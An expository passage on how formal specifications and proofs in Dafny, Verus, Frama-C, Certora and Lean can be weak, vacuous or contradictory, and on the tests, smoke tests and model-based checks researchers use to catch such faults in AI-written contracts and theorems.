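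A simpler search function shows how such a gap arises. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, report a postcondition with two parts:

- If the returned index is −1, the value is not in the array.
- If the returned index is 0 or more, the value is at that index.

If the function returns −2, neither "if" condition is true, so both parts of the contract hold. This is antecedent failure inside a contract. Adding a requirement that the index be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes it.

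Faria and colleagues found this gap without supplying a wrong output. Their programs come with tests that Dafny checks during verification, such as "searching for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 1". When Dafny verifies a call to a method, it uses only the method's contract and ignores its body. With the weak contract, the call might return −2, so Dafny cannot prove the test. For an input x with a single correct output o, Dafny has to prove

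$$\forall y\,\big(Q(x, y) \rightarrow y = o\big),$$

which means that the postcondition excludes every wrong output for x. One correct answer therefore does the work of any number of wrong ones, although only for that input, and the solver may need extra hints to find the proof.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote contracts and proofs for 110 existing programs under this system, and the tests had to verify too. In a manual comparison, 96.4% of the resulting preconditions and postconditions were equivalent to expert versions. In 7 of 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, the program verified but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing, so a verifier without the tests would have accepted these programs.

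They also use negative tests, which are statements that Dafny should *fail* to prove. Searching for 3 in the same array may return 0 or 3, so a contract is too strict if Dafny can use it to prove "the result is 0". These tests target the four contracts that differed from the expert versions. One had a postcondition that was too strict, and three had preconditions that allowed too many inputs. Claude corrected all four after seeing the results.

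### Choosing wrong outputs that test each condition

A wrong output that breaks several conditions at once is a poor test, because any one of them is enough to reject it. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, avoid this in an example from their benchmark of 189 tasks in the proof language Lean. The task is to remove the number at position 2, counting from 0, of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5], and each wrong output violates exactly one part of the postcondition:

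| Wrong output | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | the output is one item shorter than the input |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | items before the removed one stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | items after it move one place to the left |

If a model's postcondition omits one of these conditions, it accepts the matching output and the test shows what is missing.

VERINA also has a reference specification for every task. Its evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification and the reference imply each other, and uses the tests when a proof attempt is inconclusive. A proof covers all inputs and outputs, including untested ones. For 52.3% of the tasks in the original experiments, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong.

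### How much the tests miss

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several checks on the same contracts. Five language models wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks using four generation methods, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that qualified for evaluation.

A *triviality check*, which tries to prove that a postcondition is always true or a precondition always false, flagged only 104 of the accepted contracts, about 1.5%. That is far below the 94.7% of HumanEval programs that had no postcondition, presumably because all four methods required the models to write contracts. This requirement seems to prevent most empty contracts, but many of the rest have other defects. Tests with known inputs and outputs rejected 1,672, or 23.6%. Only 42.3% passed the triviality check, the tests and a comparison with the reference contract.

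Passing the tests was weak evidence that a contract was correct. Of the 4,749 contracts that passed every available test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The rest are not all wrong, because Verus can fail to prove a true statement. A failed proof was the only evidence against 55% of the contracts that at least one check flagged.

Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the tests on contracts with known differences. They started from contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to the reference, then deleted or loosened a condition in the postcondition. The tests detected 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions (80%) and missed most of the others because no test output violated the condition that had changed. They also made 72 postconditions stricter in ways that the program still satisfied. The tests detected none of these, as expected, because the correct outputs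 in the tests match what the program does.

### Translating the contract back into English

All these checks need known outputs or a reference contract, but *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) needs only the requirement in English. One language model, which does not see the requirement, describes in plain English what the contract guarantees. A second model compares that description with the requirement.

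The first model is not shown the requirement because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the contract as describing sorting. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first item of an array, but the contract removes the *last* item. The first model described the contract correctly, and the second detected the mismatch.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 362 pairs of requirements and Dafny contracts. They labelled 182 pairs as mismatched, and the program still verified in all of them. They also rewrote many good contracts without changing their meaning, so that a model could not score well by detecting edits.

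| Method | Mismatched pairs detected | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads both texts, with hints | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| *claimcheck* | 94.5% | 91.7% |

The hints, which *claimcheck* also uses, list the kinds of mismatch to look for and the rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged. Most of the improvement is in fewer false alarms, and it depends on the judge. With the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of *claimcheck* that also showed it the contract did no better than a single call with hints. The Dafny contracts come from short textbook programs, and Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be too easy to separate good systems clearly.

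### Who supplies the right answers

Specification tests that use automatically altered outputs may miss the mistakes that people and models actually make. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used "hacks" from the contest site Codeforces, which are inputs that contestants devised to break one another's faulty programs. The hacks exposed specification weaknesses that the official tests had missed. A language model that judged the same specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the executable tests caught.

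Reference specifications can be faulty too. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers identified probable defects in 36. One reference for the minimum of an array required the result to be no larger than any item but did not require it to be in the array. Eleven contracts by five models included the missing condition, and the comparison had flagged all eleven. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of them equivalent to it.

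Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, found a reference for the area of a triangle, from another benchmark, that has the form

$$a = 0 \rightarrow \big(result = 0 \land (a \neq 0 \rightarrow 2 \cdot result / a = h)\big),$$

where a is the base and h the height. The condition a = 0 governs the whole formula because of a misplaced bracket. For any triangle with a base other than zero, the formula holds vacuously, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. Nair and colleagues also show that perfect scores on outputs can hide a precondition that no input meets.

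Mistakes are hardest to detect when the same model writes the program and the specification. Suppose a model misreads "remove the front item" and writes a method that removes the last item and a contract that requires this. The proof succeeds, and the contract fully determines the output, so it is neither empty nor weak. Tests won't help if the model also supplies the expected outputs, because it will label the wrong answer as correct. VCG uses separate agents for the specification and the program, but both run on Claude Opus 4.7.

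An independent source can expose a shared mistake. Xie and colleagues took their correct outputs from programs that the contest sites had accepted. When a model in VERINA writes both the program and the specification, it must prove the program correct against the reference specification instead of its own. *claimcheck* can detect the reversed array contract, but its judge may make the same mistake if the misreading is subtler. Amster and colleagues created most of their mismatches by editing correct pairs, so their results don't show how often two models would misread a requirement the same way.

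## Proofs from contradictory assumptions

A weak postcondition lets a verifier prove something true but uninformative about a function. A faulty precondition can make every postcondition provable, including false ones. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, give an example in C, which looks like this in Dafny:

```dafny
method F(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x < 0
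  requires x > 0
  ensures r == 42
{
  r := x;
}
```

The method returns its input, so there is no reason for the result to be 42. A verifier still accepts the method, because the postcondition only has to be proved for inputs that meet the precondition. No number is both below and above zero, so no input meets the precondition, and the proof would succeed for any postcondition and any program.

A contradictory precondition usually comes to light when the function is called, because the verifier must prove that every call meets the precondition, and no call can. But nothing in the program calls its outermost functions, so a contradiction in their preconditions can go unnoticed.

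The contradiction can also come from the specification of a method that nobody has written yet. An announcement from Dafny (2023) gives an example in which a method `Find` is declared without a body. Its postcondition requires the returned position to be strictly between `start` and `end`, and the caller passes 0 and 1. No whole number meets that condition, but Dafny has no body to check, so it assumes that `Find` returns such a number. It can then prove anything about the code after the call, including that a search for 43 in [42, 43] found 42.

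### Trying to prove "false"

The standard check for contradictory assumptions, often called a *smoke test*, is to try to prove "false" from the assumptions alone. For a precondition P, the verifier attempts

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \rightarrow false\big),$$

which means that no input meets P. The engineer wants this attempt to fail and treats success as an alarm.

The smoke test is the replacement test from hardware verification, with the whole postcondition replaced by "false". Since "false" cannot hold when a program returns, a successful proof means that either no input is allowed or the program never returns on an allowed input.

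The Certora Prover checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its basic check, described in Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, tries to prove each rule a second time with all the assertions removed and `assert false` at the end. If the second version also passes, no execution reaches the end of the rule. An example in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* shows why reading the requirements may not be enough. A rule makes a deposit, transfers it to a recipient and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same record of settings, which includes the amount of currency attached. The deposit function cancels any call with no currency attached, and the transfer function cancels any call that has some. Each written requirement is reasonable, but no execution gets past both calls.

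Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, tries to prove "false" at the start of a function and at selected points inside it. Blanchard and colleagues explain that one attempt is enough for a sequence of simple assignments, since either all of them are reachable or none are. After an `if`, each branch needs its own attempt because its condition may contradict an earlier assumption.

Dafny detects contradictory assumptions from the proof of the goal itself, without running a separate proof of "false". To prove a goal, it uses the solver to show that the assumptions and the negation of the goal cannot all hold. The solver can also list which of these statements it used, as it does for the coverage tool that Tomb and Joshi describe. If the negated goal isn't on the list, either the assumptions contradict one another or the program can never reach the point where the goal is checked, and Dafny gives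 a warning.

| Tool | What it checks | When it gives a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | the rule with `assert false` as its only assertion | the rule still passes |
| Frama-C | "false" at selected points in the function | the proof succeeds |
| Dafny | which statements the original proof used | the proof did not use the goal |

Dafny's method can miss a contradiction that the other two would find, because the solver may prove the goal from a few sound assumptions without using the contradictory ones. The solver's list may also include statements that the proof didn't need, so the goal can be listed even if the proof didn't use it. In early experiments the analysis added about 30% to verification time.

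### Why failing to prove "false" is not enough

In a smoke test, the solver may prove "false", find values that satisfy all the assumptions, or stop without an answer. The last outcome is common on large programs, and Frama-C counts it as a pass, so Blanchard and colleagues describe the check as a test rather than a proof.

Suppose a function requires three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. Mathematicians have known since the 18th century that no such numbers exist, but a solver with a two-second limit is unlikely to find the proof. The smoke test would pass, although nobody could call the function correctly. The solver probably couldn't use the contradiction to prove a false postcondition. But an agent could supply the missing proof as a lemma, and then every postcondition would verify.

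The time limit affected the results when the company Thales verified a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards. The project had over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests and proved "false" in 37 of them with a limit of two seconds each. It missed five of those 37 with a one-second limit, and found no more with limits of up to ten seconds. The checks added about 20 minutes to a run of over four hours.

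All 37 alarms concerned code that the engineers knew was unreachable under the project's assumptions. The final figures therefore include no real contradictions, although the team had used the checks as a guide while writing the specification. Smoke tests have also exposed faults in Frama-C's library of axioms, and its developers have since replaced most of those axioms with statements they could prove.

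A single input that meets every assumption shows that the assumptions are consistent. If a satisfies P, then P(a) → false is false, so no sound verifier can prove ∀x (P(x) → false). Suppose `x < 0` in the method above should have been `x < 10`. After this correction, the input 5 meets both requirements, so they are consistent. It also shows that the postcondition is false, because the method returns 5.

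The example has to satisfy all the assumptions, including any axioms and the contracts of functions without a body. For `Find`, that means writing a body that meets the contract, which is impossible when `start` is 0 and `end` is 1. For a point inside a function, it means running the function to that point while satisfying every condition along the way. Even then, the example shows only that the assumptions are consistent. They can still be too restrictive, as with the precondition `x == 5`, which excludes nearly every input a caller might want.

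A *model finder* automatically searches for an example that meets a given set of assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions Nitpick, which looks for small finite counterexamples in the proof assistant Isabelle. A counterexample to "these assumptions imply false" is an example that meets them all. Similar tools are harder to build for Lean, whose type system is richer.

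### A theorem about an impossible list

Lean theorems can have the same fault as the method that returned 42. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a subtle case while using AI agents to translate the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference work, into Lean.

The entry concerns the Fresnel integral

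$$C(z) = \int_0^z \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi t^2}{2}\right) dt$$

and the complex numbers zₙ = xₙ + iyₙ at which it equals zero. It describes the zeros with positive x and y, arranged by increasing absolute value, and gives approximate formulas for xₙ and yₙ when n is large. The Lean version assumed that:

- every number in the sequence is a zero of C with positive real and imaginary parts;
- the *real parts* strictly increase along the sequence;
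- every such zero of C appears in the sequence.

If x + iy is a zero of the function, so is its mirror image y + ix. Far along the sequence, x is large and y is close to 0, so the mirror image has a real part close to 0. Some of these mirror images have a smaller real part than the first number in the sequence. The sequence must include them because it contains every zero, but it cannot include them because its real parts only increase. No such sequence exists, so the theorem holds vacuously.

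The agent had written "real part" where the source has "absolute value", but correcting that alone would not repair the theorem. The numbers x + iy and y + ix have the same absolute value, so a complete list cannot be in *strictly* increasing order of absolute value either. A consistent version could list only the zeros with y smaller than x. Trying to construct a sequence that met the original hypotheses would have exposed this problem.

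The language models judged the Lean theorem faithful to its source, and the proof compiled. Mei and Douglas caught the mistake by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the same proof again. It still compiled, so the proof did not depend on what the conclusion said. Like Dafny's warning, this check needs a finished proof and can miss a contradiction that the proof did not use.

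The full method combines this check with model judges and numerical tests. Of 471 statements about special functions, it accepted 105, 5 of which were wrong. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, 28 of which were wrong. But the full method rejected 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 rejected 18%. On three outside datasets, the vacuity check flagged 39 statements, and 21 of these were false alarms. Two of those datasets had no finished proofs, so there the check could only test whether very simple proof methods were enough.

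### Filtering machine-written theorems

Developers who train theorem provers need many formal statements, but those with contradictory assumptions are useless as training data. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, had a model translate 869,659 competition problems into Lean. One translation assumed that *every* complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and concluded that an angle was 5π/3. To check for a contradiction, they had the model try to prove the same statement with "False" as its conclusion. The model succeeded by setting z to 1, which violates the first assumption because 1² is not −1, so they discarded the statement.

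After this filter and another for quality, 712,073 statements remained, but at least 20% of the model's statements were still incorrect. Xin and colleagues therefore searched simultaneously for a proof of each conclusion and a proof of its negation, stopping when either search succeeded. This saves time on false statements but does not detect contradictory hypotheses, from which both the conclusion and its negation follow.

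False and vacuous statements are easy to confuse. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated problem about four different primes as having contradictory premises, because the theorem gives their sum as 190 when it must be 17. But 2, 3, 5 and 7 are primes that add up to 17, so the premises can hold and the conclusion is false. The prover detected the mistake by proving the negation, whereas a vacuous theorem would have been provable as stated.

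False statements lower a prover's score because no prover can prove them, while vacuous ones can raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm. Of these, 199 were unproved axioms and 79 were statements with counterexamples, so vacuous theorems were a minority.

One vacuous theorem came from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. It formalized an olympiad problem about a repeating sequence with shortest period N, and assumed that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. This contradicts the assumption, so a short proof from the contradiction was enough to prove the theorem without solving the olympiad problem.

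### Proving the wrong problem

A theorem can also be too easy to prove when its hypotheses are consistent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from the collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, which a smoke test would not have detected, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

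*Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven suspicious patterns in machine-translated algebra problems. Some theorems conclude only "True", and others rely on a separate definition that sets the central concept to "True", which a reader of the theorem won't see. These are the mathematical counterparts of a weak postcondition, and a search for contradictory hypotheses misses them too.

Attempts to prove a statement can reveal such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, includes regular AI runs that either solve a problem or lead to a revision of its statement. However, provers expose false statements more clearly than easy ones. In *MechGeo* (2026), a prover proved 145 of 200 machine-translated geometry statements and refuted 45. A refutation shows an error in the translation or the original problem, but a wrong translation can still be provable.

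| Mistake in the formal statement | Example | Can a prover prove it? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses contradict one another | Fresnel zeros | yes | a proof of "false" |
| The statement is weaker than intended | Erdős Problem 124 | yes | a suspiciously easy proof, or comparison with the source |
| The statement is false | four primes with sum 190 | no | a counterexample |

### What a checked proof settles

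The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean can check, from what the theorem means, which Lean can't check. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which, among other checks, rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms. But an impossible hypothesis is part of the theorem, not an added axiom, so nothing in the Fresnel theorem would cause comparator to reject it.

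Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) applies the distinction to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Such code does not verify the paper's main theorem, even if it compiles and the theorem it does state is not vacuous.

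Comparing a statement with its source can take a lot of work. In November 2026, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

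That evidence is strong against some mistakes and weak against others. An error that removed a group from the list would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But an error that made one entry broad enough to cover every group, or defined "simple" so that no group qualified, would have made the theorem easier to prove.

*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) shows how mathematicians can deal with this risk. Its Lean proof of a result in geometry originally assumed several results from the literature. If any of them was false as formalized, the main theorems could hold vacuously. The team had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to refute one of these assumptions or to prove a theorem stronger than they thought possible, which would have suggested that the assumptions were contradictory.

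The agent did neither, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. A contradiction would have been hard to derive from them in Lean, so an attempt to prove "false" could easily have missed the errors. The team then proved the borrowed results in Lean one by one, and each proof removed an assumption from the main theorems.
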